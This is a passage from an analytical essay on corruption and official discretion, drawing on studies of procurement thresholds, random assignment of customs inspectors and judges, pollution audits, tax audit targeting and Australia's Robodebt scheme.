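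Ukraine's submission to the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) describes procurement as still particularly vulnerable to corruption and anticompetitive practices. These figures cover only purchases made under Prozorro, so nobody can tell from them how much corruption it has prevented.

Brazil has automated some of the checking. Its Office of the Comptroller General, the federal government's internal auditor, built a program called ALICE that collects information on new tenders every day. It is meant to catch problems early enough to prevent a loss (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022). Federal and other buyers publish more than 500 notices a day on the platforms ALICE covers, so auditors would struggle to read them all. ALICE raises alerts, and a person decides what to do about them. The alerts could help catch tailored specifications, which an auction site would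 simply publish.

According to the trade website Nova Lei Licitação, the Comptroller General's office credits ALICE with prompting 206 preventive audits since 2024, covering purchases worth 25.57 billion reais, and with saving 257 million reais, about 1 percent of the value of those purchases. The savings figure is the office's own, and some alerts turn out to be wrong. Defence ministry auditors checked alerts on the ministry's purchases in 2025, according to the Brazilian government's *Matriz de Evidências*. One alert flagged a requirement for firms to hold a professional registration. The auditors found that the alert had no proper basis, because firms had to show the registration only after winning the contract, and the requirement had not disqualified anybody.

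Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), a separate audit body, is testing a more ambitious version that looks for overpricing, suspicious links between firms and wording that restricts competition. Its presentation *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) describes a pilot with eight organisations that analyses 1.5 million items a month and has quadrupled productivity. The estimate of potential savings is much weaker because it assumes that 5 percent of $20 billion in purchases that might be at risk is real overcharging. It would be more useful to know how many alerts auditors confirm and how many rigged tenders ALICE misses, based on a random sample of tenders that raised no alert.

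### When buyers can choose the bidders

These reforms are worthwhile only if buyers with more freedom would misuse it. Value thresholds offer a way to test this. Many countries let officials invite a few firms to bid for small contracts but require an open auction above a certain value. If the threshold is €300,000, a contract worth €299,000 should be much like one worth €301,000, so a jump in prices or quality at the threshold is probably due to the procedure. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is better than simply comparing negotiated contracts with open auctions, because officials often choose the procedure, and corrupt officials may choose differently from honest ones. It stops working if buyers can choose which side of the threshold their contracts fall on.

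A 2011 law in Hungary let agencies skip the open auction for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forints, about $90,000, if they invited at least three firms. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied about 51,000 non-construction contracts from 2009 to 2014. After the reform, a large spike of contracts appeared just below the limit, with a gap just above it, a clear sign that officials could set expected values to avoid the auction.

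The spike seems to come mostly from agencies buying less than they otherwise would have, either to avoid the paperwork of an auction or to keep control over who won. Agencies could also have produced it by splitting large projects into small ones, but the spike was still there when Szucs added up each agency's contracts with each firm over a year. This test would miss a project that an agency split between several firms.

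In a simple comparison at the limit, discretion is associated with prices 9 percent higher and winning firms 32 percent less productive. But corrupt or incompetent agencies are more likely to keep their contracts under the limit, and they would probably choose worse firms in an open auction too. Szucs used contracts from before the reform to correct for this sorting, and estimated that discretion raised prices by 8 percent and lowered productivity by 12 percent. The productivity result is more convincing because the price measure compares the winning bid with the agency's own estimate, which an agency that wants to stay under the limit has a reason to set too low.

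Political favouritism explains part of the demand for discretion. When a firm with ties to the governing party took part, agencies were willing to give up an extra 25 percentage points of the contract's value to avoid an auction. But Szucs's simulations put the best limit on discretion at about 6 million forints, not zero. A low limit gives the worst agencies a reason to shrink their contracts to stay under it, so they spend less public money badly. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), also finds that discretion raises prices and leads agencies to choose less productive firms.

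Italian evidence on discretion is much more favourable. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) studied public works around a €300,000 limit, below which officials could more easily restrict an auction to firms they invited. As the economists explain on VoxEU, results under discretion were no worse on most measures, even though the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly from the same buyer, which can look like favouritism. Discounts and cost overruns did not change, and very close to the limit there were signs that discretion shortened the work. Firms that had performed better in the past were also more likely to win again. A buyer who can choose whom to invite can reward a contractor for finishing on time, which is difficult in an open auction.

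The economists left out road works because too many of those contracts were just under the limit. This made the comparison cleaner but may have removed some of the worst contracts. Decarolis and colleagues found that firms and officials under investigation were both more common in road building than in constructing public buildings.

Decarolis and colleagues looked for corruption more directly in a study published in its final form in 2025. Italy's internal security agency searched a confidential police database for the owners and managers of firms that had won road and building contracts between 2000 and 2016. According to a 2023 draft, firms with at least one person under investigation for corruption or a related crime had won 17 percent of more than 200,000 contracts. Officials who negotiated with invited firms were no more likely to choose a firm with someone under investigation than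 officials who held open auctions, unless they invited fewer firms than the law normally required. In that case the probability was 1.9 percentage points higher. It was 1 point higher when officials scored quality as well as price, as they had in Santa Maria Capua Vetere.

By 2011 Italy had raised the limit for negotiated awards to €1 million, and their share of contracts rose from 10 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that the number of suspect winners rose by only 0.05 percent as a result, while delays fell by 14 percent. I trust the estimate for delays more than the one for suspect winners.

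Investigations typically start with a complaint from a losing bidder, and an official who controls the invitations can leave out anyone likely to complain. The police may therefore miss corruption in negotiated awards that look competitive. Some of the people they investigate may also be innocent.

### Why the countries differ

The Hungarian study left out construction and the Italian ones concentrated on it, which could explain part of the difference. A buyer gains little from knowing who sells office supplies, but can learn a lot from a builder's record about whether a school will be ready by September.

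Supervision probably matters too. In Italy, officials under investigation were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use the procedures that Decarolis and colleagues consider risky. But those procedures were 1.9 points less common in administrations where at least one official was under investigation. The researchers suggest that higher authorities allow less discretion where they expect abuse. In Hungary, agencies favoured firms with ties to the governing party, so their superiors may have had less reason to stop them.

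Decarolis and colleagues conclude that competition among invited firms lets a government benefit from discretion without much extra corruption. The Hungarian evidence suggests this is too optimistic as a general rule, because Hungary also required at least three invitations. An official can meet such a requirement by inviting the favourite and two friendly firms that will lose on purpose. This was harder to do in Italy, where officials invited seven firms on average in negotiated awards, so six firms would have had to cooperate.

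Research from elsewhere in Europe fits this pattern. *Public procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) notes that studies of countries with high perceived corruption tend to find that discretion makes purchasing worse. In the Czech Republic, contracts also cluster below the thresholds, and *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that limiting discretion lowered final prices. But in an experiment in Pakistan, giving purchasing officers more autonomy reduced prices, so a country's reputation for corruption isn't enough to predict whether discretion will make purchasing worse.

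Agencies within one country can also differ. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found that Italian administrations under appointed officials pushed contract values just below the thresholds, while those under elected officials did not. Written law may also be a poor guide to how much freedom buyers have in practice. Bulgaria has brought its procurement rules into line with the EU's, but *Procuring misallocation* (2024) presents evidence that Bulgarian contracting authorities can still steer contracts.

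## Assigning cases at random: how it works and how it is rigged

No formula works well for deciding what a second-hand machine is worth or which side broke a contract. Some reformers would therefore leave these decisions to officials but assign the cases at random. If the inspector is chosen by lot after the importer has filed his papers, the two can't agree on a bribe beforehand, and an inspector who can't pick his own cases can't promise anyone a favour.

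Chalendard and colleagues cite a count of 162 countries that assign judges at random to deter corruption. More than 100 customs agencies use the same clearance software as Madagascar, which by default assigns declarations at random, with an adjustment for workload. Random assignment is inexpensive, and officials can still use their soft information. It also doesn't turn away honest people with faulty records, as a fixed rule can. But it wastes some expertise, since an inspector who knows textiles may be assigned machinery.

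### What one bribed inspector is worth

The importer in the earlier example declares a $100,000 machine at $40,000 to save $12,000 in duty. Suppose the port has 16 inspectors, one of whom will accept the false value for an $840 bribe. If the importer can choose his inspector, he gains $11,160 every time. If the port assigns inspectors by a fair lottery, he gets that one in only 1 case out of 16.

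He also has to write down the false value before he knows who will read it. If honest inspectors always notice it and fine him $6,000 on top of the full duty, he makes $11,160 in 1 case of 16 and loses $6,000 in the other 15. That is an average loss of about $4,900 per shipment, so he would do better to declare the true value.

This depends heavily on how many of the other inspectors also take bribes. If k of the 16 take bribes at the same price, the average result of a false declaration is (k/16 × 11,160) − ((16 − k)/16 × 6,000).

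| Inspectors who take bribes, out of 16 | Average result per false declaration |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$4,928 |
| 3 | −$2,783 |
| 5 | −$638 |
| 6 | +$435 |
| 10 | +$4,725 |

Cheating becomes profitable again once six of the 16 inspectors are corrupt, even if nobody rigs the draw. A smaller fine, or honest inspectors who sometimes miss the false value, would lower that number. Random assignment therefore protects a mostly honest service well but does little for a mostly corrupt one, which needs the protection more.

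An importer who faces a mostly honest service could try to recruit more inspectors, but anyone he approaches might report him. If each person has a 5 percent chance of doing so, he has only a 44 percent chance of approaching all 16 without being reported. If he approaches just one inspector and the person who runs the draw, that chance is 90 percent.

Bribing whoever runs the draw is therefore more profitable. It raises the chance of getting the bribed inspector from 1 in 16 to a certainty, and the importer's profit from nothing to $11,160 per shipment, so he can afford a bribe of several thousand dollars. The sums are larger for a customs broker, who clears goods for many importers. At Madagascar's main port, the average broker handled 173 declarations in half a year. A fair draw would send about 11 of them to the inspector he had bribed. If 40 of his shipments were like this one, a rigged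 draw could earn him up to $446,400.

### When the lot picks a corrupt judge

Random assignment determines which judge hears a case, but the parties soon learn the judge's name, so a litigant can wait until then to decide whether to offer a bribe. If an honest judge would merely refuse, he loses nothing by trying. In customs, by contrast, an importer has to declare a false value before an official is drawn, so he stands to lose if the official is honest.

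Something like this seems to happen in Russia's commercial courts, which handle disputes between companies and between companies and the state. *Corruption and Property Rights* (Szakonyi and Gans-Morse, 2024, preliminary draft) looked at all 366 judges who heard such cases in Moscow and the surrounding province between 2011 and 2018. It found no instance of an honest judge reporting a litigant for offering a bribe. According to press accounts, judges' relatives and close friends often carry the offers. One experienced lawyer put the average bribe at €25,000.

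To identify judges who might be corrupt, the researchers compared judges' public asset declarations with car registers, some of them leaked. They flagged judges who had failed to declare a luxury car, or whose family's cars were worth on average more than twice the household's declared income for the year. Forty-two judges, or 11.5 percent, met at least one of these criteria. If every judge hears the same number of cases, a litigant has about a 1 in 9 chance of getting a flagged judge.

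The flagged judges were more likely than their colleagues to find for companies in disputes with government agencies, especially when a lot of money was at stake. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse think this is because companies can offer bribes and agencies usually can't. The flagged judges particularly favoured companies with bad reputations, such as those on an official list of dishonest suppliers. This makes it less likely that they were simply protecting businesses from a greedy state. Losing parties appealed these rulings more often, but the evidence that higher courts overturned them more often is weak.

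An expensive car does not prove bribery, since a judge may have inherited money or received a gift. The researchers also found ten judges the authorities had investigated or prosecuted over corruption. Two were among the 42 flagged judges and eight among the other 324. The rate is higher in the flagged group, but ten cases are too few to show much about how good the test is.

Random assignment gives every judge a similar mix of cases, so an auditor can compare their decisions directly. Without it, judges can explain an odd record by pointing to the cases they chose or were given. Random assignment may be worth having for this reason even where it does little to prevent bribery.

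Drawing several judges for one case also helps. Panels of three hear appeals in the Russian commercial courts. If 11.5 percent of appeal judges were corrupt and each panel were drawn by lot, a panel would have a corrupt majority less than 4 percent of the time.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Another way to deal with officials who sell their decisions after the draw is to check their work. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories that could pollute heavily must file an environmental audit every year. They normally hire and pay the auditor themselves, so he has good reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this arrangement with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

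Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. The low price makes sense if many auditors never took all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, which the researchers chose at random, came under new rules:

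- The researchers drew the auditor by lot, and the plant had to use him.
- A central fund paid him a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of his readings.
- In the second year, his pay depended on how well his readings matched theirs, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

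The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character. But some cheating continued. For particles, 39 percent of auditors' readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

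Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because they face the regulator's harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

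Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Two findings hint that the other parts mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Audit firms that the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, probably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

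Each part would be weak alone. If random assignment were the only change, an auditor paid 24,000 rupees for a job that costs 40,000 to do properly would still have to skip the samples. Higher pay alone wouldn't help, because he could keep it and take a bribe as well. And if back-checks were added but plants could still choose their auditor, he would weigh the risk of being caught against the business that a reputation for leniency brings in.

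The researchers ran the draw themselves, and no factory owner had an obvious way to influence them. A permanent scheme would have to give that job to an official or a contractor, whom an owner might be able to influence. People have similar doubts about any draw that an interested party controls, such as the one Poland's justice ministry runs to assign judges to cases.

### A rigged draw in Madagascar

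Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, collects more than three quarters of the country's non-oil customs revenue. Between 2015 and 2018 it had 16 inspectors on average, and each oversaw about $17 million in taxes a year. They earned roughly $11,000, or 21 times the country's income per head, plus a share of any fines they imposed, which in the usual theory gave them good reasons to be honest. But when Chalendard and colleagues surveyed inspectors across the country, only 23 percent believed that their colleagues acted with integrity, and only 6 percent said that anyone punished unethical behaviour.

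About 46 brokers did most of the business with these inspectors. Many had worked in customs or had hired people who had, and brokers and inspectors mixed socially in a small town. The clearance software was supposed to keep them apart at work by sending each new declaration to whichever inspector had the shortest queue. A fast inspector would get more declarations than a slow one, but she should get about the same share of every broker's business. The port manager could move a declaration to another inspector, for instance when someone was ill.

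The obvious way to check the draw would be to look at who had the shortest queue when each declaration came in. The software kept no record of this. So Chalendard and colleagues looked for inspectors who saw too much of a particular broker. They called their measure the excess interaction share:

excess interaction share = the inspector's share of this broker's declarations − her expected share under the official rules

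In the simpler of their two methods, the expected share is the inspector's share of all declarations at the port. Suppose an inspector handles one sixteenth of the port's declarations, or 6.25 percent. She should get about 11 of a broker's 173 declarations. If she gets 40, her actual share is 23.1 percent and her excess interaction share is 16.9 percentage points.

Even a fair draw won't give her exactly 11, so the researchers needed to know how far above 11 chance could plausibly take her. In this simple example, she would get 20 or more about six times in 1,000, and 40 less than once in a billion. The real calculation is harder because nobody knows an inspector's true speed, only how many declarations she happened to handle. The researchers therefore simulated the draw on a computer:

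1. They generated 1,000 sets of plausible speeds for the inspectors.
2. For each set, they dealt out the broker's declarations at random 10,000 times and noted the number that an inspector would exceed only 1 percent of the time.
3. They flagged the inspector and broker only if the real number was above that mark for at least 99 percent of the 1,000 sets.

The strictness is necessary because 16 inspectors and 46 brokers make 736 pairs. A plain 1 percent test would flag about seven of those pairs by chance every half-year, even in a port with no corruption.

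Between January 2015 and November 2017, 10.3 percent of declarations went to an inspector who was paired with the broker suspiciously often. A second method, which allowed for the day of the week and the type of goods, gave 10.1 percent. The test flagged few declarations where the broker had little to gain from a friendly inspector. It flagged none of those exempt from tax, and 1 percent of those from trusted companies whose goods customs didn't inspect.

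The suspicious declarations also offered the most to gain from cheating. They had higher tax rates, higher risk scores and lower declared prices than comparable goods. About half could each have brought in more than $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of the others. Yet inspectors were easier on them. For every 10 points of excess interaction share, inspectors cleared goods about four hours faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of 8 percent.

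Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the suspicious declarations would have brought in 26 percent more tax, or nearly $3,000 more per declaration, if inspectors had treated them like the rest. The port's total revenue would have been 3 percent higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses and five brokers for more than 70 percent.

Nobody saw the bribes, so the researchers inferred them from the pattern. They tested several innocent explanations, such as inspectors being busy, knowing a broker's habits or specialising in certain goods, and none accounted for it. People at the port also provided some evidence. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations". An outside auditor noticed long queues at the office of the head of IT, who normally had no reason to meet the public. The auditor also found that staff were using the software's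 administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal.

Most of the rigging happened in the IT department. The port manager reassigned only 6 percent of declarations, but his changes made the rigging worse. Brokers seem to have paid to get the inspector they wanted, as well as for the inspector's decision.

The corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their honest colleagues because the rigged draw gave them the most valuable shipments. They collected much less than they should have on those shipments, but a manager who looked only at average revenue would have mistaken some of them for top performers. Anyone who judges officials by results therefore needs to know how those officials got their cases.

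The test also can't distinguish an honest port from a completely corrupt one. Brokers need to rig the draw only if some inspectors are honest. If all 16 took bribes at the same price, brokers would have no reason to rig it, and the excess interaction share would be close to zero. The 3 percent loss also leaves out any deals brokers made with fairly drawn inspectors.

### Handing the draw to an outside firm

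The head of customs acted on an early version of these findings. He suspended the head of IT and punished some inspectors or pressed them to retire. From 18 November 2017, GasyNet, an outside company that already did risk analysis for customs, used its own software to assign inspectors to cases at random. Suspicious pairings almost disappeared, and tax revenue rose.

After about four months the pairings came back. GasyNet could assign a declaration only if the customs computer notified it of the declaration, and customs IT staff had found a way to switch off these notifications temporarily. A broker could register his shipment during the gap and have it sent to the inspector he wanted. Over the year, staff withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2 percent) from random assignment, including some from brokers who happened to register during a gap.

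The declarations withheld from GasyNet's random draw tended to go to the same inspectors as before the reform. GasyNet's own assignments produced hardly any suspicious pairings, except during some months when strikes left fewer inspectors at work.

About 36 percent of the withheld declarations, or roughly 460, went to an inspector who was paired with the broker suspiciously often. They made up 2.6 percent of all declarations that year, down from 10.3 percent before the reform. Lost revenue fell much less, from 3 percent of the port's total to an estimated 2.6 percent. These declarations should have brought in more than twice as much tax as they did, about $11,200 more each. The estimates are crude, but the brokers seem to have kept the scheme for the shipments where it was most profitable.

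GasyNet found the missing declarations by comparing its own list with the list of everything that had cleared customs. This test is much simpler than the excess interaction share, and anyone who assigns cases at random can run it every day. It works only if someone outside the IT department can get both lists. Customs eventually stopped the trick by improving its IT infrastructure, according to Chalendard and colleagues.

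The published version of *Corruption in Customs* (2023) describes the trick as having "rejuvenated systemic corruption". That is fair, but the reform also made the corruption easier to see, because each rigged case was now missing from a list. Before the reform, researchers needed years of data and thousands of simulations to find the corruption.

### Steering the draw in American courts

People outside the court system can also get around random assignment without bribing anyone, for instance by filing in a court with only one judge. American patent owners can often choose where to sue. In 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only judge in Waco, a division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. The division had been getting about one patent case a month, but by 2021 it was getting a quarter of all patent cases in the country.

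In July 2022 the district began spreading Waco's new patent cases across its twelve judges. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) found that Albright's share of them fell from 100 percent to 11 percent. The number of new cases fell by 71 percent, from 76 a month to 22. Most of the patent owners who had been suing there stopped filing new cases in the district.

Plaintiffs seem to have liked Albright's lawful way of running cases. Ganglmair and colleagues explain that he scheduled trials early, which can keep a defendant from getting the patent office to review the patent first. Once cases were assigned at random, the researchers could compare his with his colleagues' and confirm that his got earlier trial dates. Defendants in his court were also less likely to ask to pause the case or to argue that the invention was not the kind of thing a patent can cover.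 Two of the three researchers had funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, but the fall in filings is large enough to leave little doubt that plaintiffs had been choosing the judge.

Under the new rule, cases related to an earlier one can still go to the same judge without a draw, and the researchers left these cases out of their figures. Other courts have not followed. In March 2024 the federal judiciary's policymaking body urged district courts to avoid predictable assignments, but its guidance isn't binding. The Northern District of Texas, which also has single-judge divisions, declined to change how it assigns cases.

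Bankruptcy lawyers have found a way to influence which trustee is assigned to a case, although the assignment is supposed to be random. When someone files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the court assigns a trustee, usually a private lawyer, to examine the debtor's finances and sell his property to pay creditors. *One Size Fits None*, by Pang and Shehada, explains that trustees generally earn more when they find more to sell. Trustees also vary a lot in how much they recover, so a debtor's lawyer may strongly prefer some trustees to others.

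Morrison, Pang and Zytnick found in *Manipulating Random Assignment* that trustees in Chicago and parts of New York had substantially different kinds of cases, which shouldn't happen under a random draw. They present evidence that lawyers timed their filings to get some trustees and avoid others. Cases filed by debtors without lawyers, who are among the poorest, were evenly spread across trustees. This is good evidence against a simple software fault, which would have affected those cases too. It also means that debtors without lawyers are more likely than others to get the trustees whom lawyers avoid. Los Angeles had less of this because it ran its draw differently.

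Timing matters because courts often try to keep workloads even. If one judge has just received a huge case, the next case will probably go to another judge, so a lawyer who wants to avoid the first judge can improve the odds by filing quickly. Hüther and Kleiner, in *Are Judges Randomly Assigned to Chapter 11 Bankruptcies?*, found signs of this in company bankruptcies between 2010 and 2020. Hedge funds that have made unsecured loans usually recover more if the company reorganises than if a judge orders its liquidation. Companies with such lenders were more likely to get a judge who rarely ordered liquidation, even in courts that officially assigned judges at random. Indarte (2022), in a discussion of the paper, puts the difference in judges' liquidation rates at 3.3 percentage points, or about a third.

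Suspicions of this kind are old. In the early 1980s, eight of 13 large corporate bankruptcies in New York went to the same judge despite a random draw, according to the Daily Journal. In November 2021, New York's southern district began requiring random assignment for its largest cases, according to the LSTA, a loan-market trade association.

Toamasina's rule of sending each declaration to the shortest queue has the same weakness, since a broker who knows the queues can guess who will get the next one. Assigning cases purely by lot would fix this but could leave workloads uneven. If a court with three judges assigns six large bankruptcies this way, there is a 30 percent chance that one judge gets four or more. The Kelley School of Business, where Kleiner teaches, notes that this is a concern because earlier research found that being busy affects judges' decisions. Hüther and Kleiner also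 suggest appointing more judges, which would make the next assignment harder to predict even if the court kept balancing workloads.

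## The case for leaving officials their discretion

A lottery treats officials as interchangeable, and a formula treats two cases as identical whenever their recorded facts match. Defenders of discretion think both reforms waste officials' soft information. A tax inspector may have noticed that a shop with almost no declared sales is full every afternoon, and a manager may know which of her lawyers panics before a deadline. Defenders also want somebody to have the power to depart from the rule in unforeseen cases.

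This argument doesn't need officials to be honest. Suppose an honest official's decisions do T times as much good as a rule's, and officials sell a share s of their decisions, which then do no good at all. Discretion is still better as long as (1 − s) × T is more than 1, or in other words:

s < 1 − 1/T

If officials are twice as effective as the rule, they can sell almost half their decisions and still be better for the public than the rule. If they are only 10 percent more effective, the limit is 9 percent. The formula sets the limit too high for officials who extort money from honest people, because the decisions they sell do harm, but it shows how much the limit depends on T. Several field experiments have measured something close to T.

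### Knowing where to look

In Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers tested new rules for private pollution auditors, the regulator's own inspectors also visit factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment that roughly doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random.

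The extra inspections barely reduced pollution. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, explains that most of the effect came from some factories moving from just above the legal limit to just below it. The extra visits found many more factories polluting at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times. The regulator already knew about most of these heavy polluters. It visited half of all factories less than once a year, but could visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It also punished only the worst offenders, sometimes by closing them down, so an average factory was unlikely to be punished even if it was inspected daily.

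Duflo and colleagues use a model of how the regulator and the factories behave to calculate that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But they conclude that the regulator's information is poor, because it judges a whole year's pollution from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 10 out of 100 factories are gross polluters, and the regulator can make 20 visits. Random visits would find two of the ten on average. If the regulator instead visits the 20 factories it most suspects and is right about six, it finds three times as many, even though most of its suspicions are wrong and it misses four gross polluters.

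The model behind the threefold figure assumes that the regulator chooses its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. A corrupt regulator might visit the dirtiest factories just as often, because they would pay the most to stay open. The figure therefore can't show that officials could sell up to two thirds of their decisions, the limit with T at 3, before random inspection became the better choice. The raw finding that officials knew where the worst polluters were doesn't depend on this assumption. Inspectors also recorded extreme readings, which they would hardly have done if they were selling clean reports to everyone.

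Senegal's tax authority compared officials with an algorithm more directly. Inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme, and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, uncovered 47 percent less evasion and were less cost-effective than the inspectors' audits. They also did not reduce corruption.

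The evidence that inspectors did better is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of the gap, because the estimate has changed a lot. An early version, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), found about the same rate of evasion in both halves. In 2024, Brockmeyer still described the amounts as similar, and she reported that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. A 2025 version by Bachas and colleagues then put the shortfall at 89 percent, and a revision lowered it to 47 percent. The abstracts don't explain the change. In January 2026, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. A simple calculation error is therefore unlikely, but rerunning the code can't show whether the economists made the right choices about what to count.

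Part of the gap may also exist because inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits, and an audit that is never started can't uncover anything. Brockmeyer noted that the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain why inspectors did this. They may have known that a firm had closed or that its owner was powerful, or they may just have disliked working on cases they hadn't picked.

The Senegal result is still the best evidence for discretion, because the comparison already accounts for some corruption. If inspectors had been taking money to leave the biggest evaders off their lists or to hide what they found, their own audits would have uncovered less evasion, but they uncovered more. The comparison leaves out any money that inspectors extorted from honest firms, since that would not appear as evasion.

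### The cost of asking permission

Officials can also waste public money by checking each other. In Punjab, Pakistan, an officer who buys paper or printer toner for a government office normally needs the provincial accounts office to approve the purchase before the supplier gets paid. The check is meant to prevent fraud, but some approvers hold the paperwork until the end of the financial year, and suppliers who expect to wait months for payment will probably charge more.

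*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment, run with the Punjab government, on 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts. Some officers got more autonomy: cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that the accounts office could demand. Others could earn a bonus for getting good value. A third group got both, and the rest got neither. Because the officers were buying standard goods, the researchers could compare the prices they paid for items of the same quality.

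Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9 percent without lowering quality, while the bonus alone had little effect on average. Autonomy saved the most where the approver tended to delay, and the bonus worked only where he didn't. This makes sense because a bonus is not much use to an officer whose supplier charges extra to cover the approver's delays, and an officer whose approvals already come through on time gains little from skipping them.

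Klitgaard's formula predicts the opposite result, since the reform gave officers more discretion and made them less accountable. But the approver also had discretion, and he had a monopoly on approving payments. The experiment saved money by trusting junior staff instead of a superior who could hold up payments. The payment reform in Bihar also saved money by taking such superiors out of the loop, but it used software to do so.

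Punjab's officers made small, routine purchases, and the researchers recorded what they paid, so an officer who paid double for printer paper would have stood out. An official who buys one bridge every ten years would be much harder to judge by results, and I wouldn't expect the same reform to work in that case.

### When nobody can stop the rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, is the standard warning about rules that run without anyone to stop them. The government wanted to recover overpayments from welfare recipients. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the two didn't match, it automatically raised a debt.

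The calculation works for people who earn the same amount all year. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. People who claim benefits for part of a year often have incomes like this, so the rule worked worst for the people it covered.

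An official who asked to see her payslips would have noticed the mistake. The government had used algorithms to look for overpayments before, but Robodebt differed in its lack of human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. It also left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money, a law clinic director told the legal magazine LSJ in *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. This could be difficult because the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

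In November 2019, the Australian government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. The following year it settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens political party, attributes to the Commission an estimate that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million.

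Robodebt repeated the same error, in the same direction, for everyone with an irregular income. A bribed official could not easily have done that much damage, because a corrupt or careless officer handles a limited number of cases and his colleagues will often make different mistakes.

But many people did try to stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme carried on. The Prime Minister of Australia accused ministers of ignoring warnings from public servants and legal experts. He was criticising his political opponents, but the tribunal's decisions support the general point. Each decision dealt with one person's debt, and the department kept sending out others. Requiring an official to approve each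 debt would have prevented many of the mistakes, but ending the scheme took someone with the power to suspend the rule. Governments could make suspension automatic, for instance once a tribunal has overturned a rule's results a certain number of times.

### What the algorithms had to work with

A rule may do worse than officials because they know things that nobody can write down, or because its designers ignored available facts. The second reason is a much weaker argument for discretion, since a designer can add the missing facts to the next version. Robodebt is an example of the second. A person's earnings in a particular fortnight can be written down, and an official with only the annual total could not have worked them out any better than the software could.

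A recent experiment in Peru is harder to classify. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied how the national environmental agency assigns cases to the legal analysts who prepare penalties against companies. A case expires if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months of notifying the company of the charges, or twelve with an extension. Managers used to decide which analyst got which case. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm to finish as many cases as possible and keep workloads even. It estimated how long each case would take and filled every analyst's list up to capacity.

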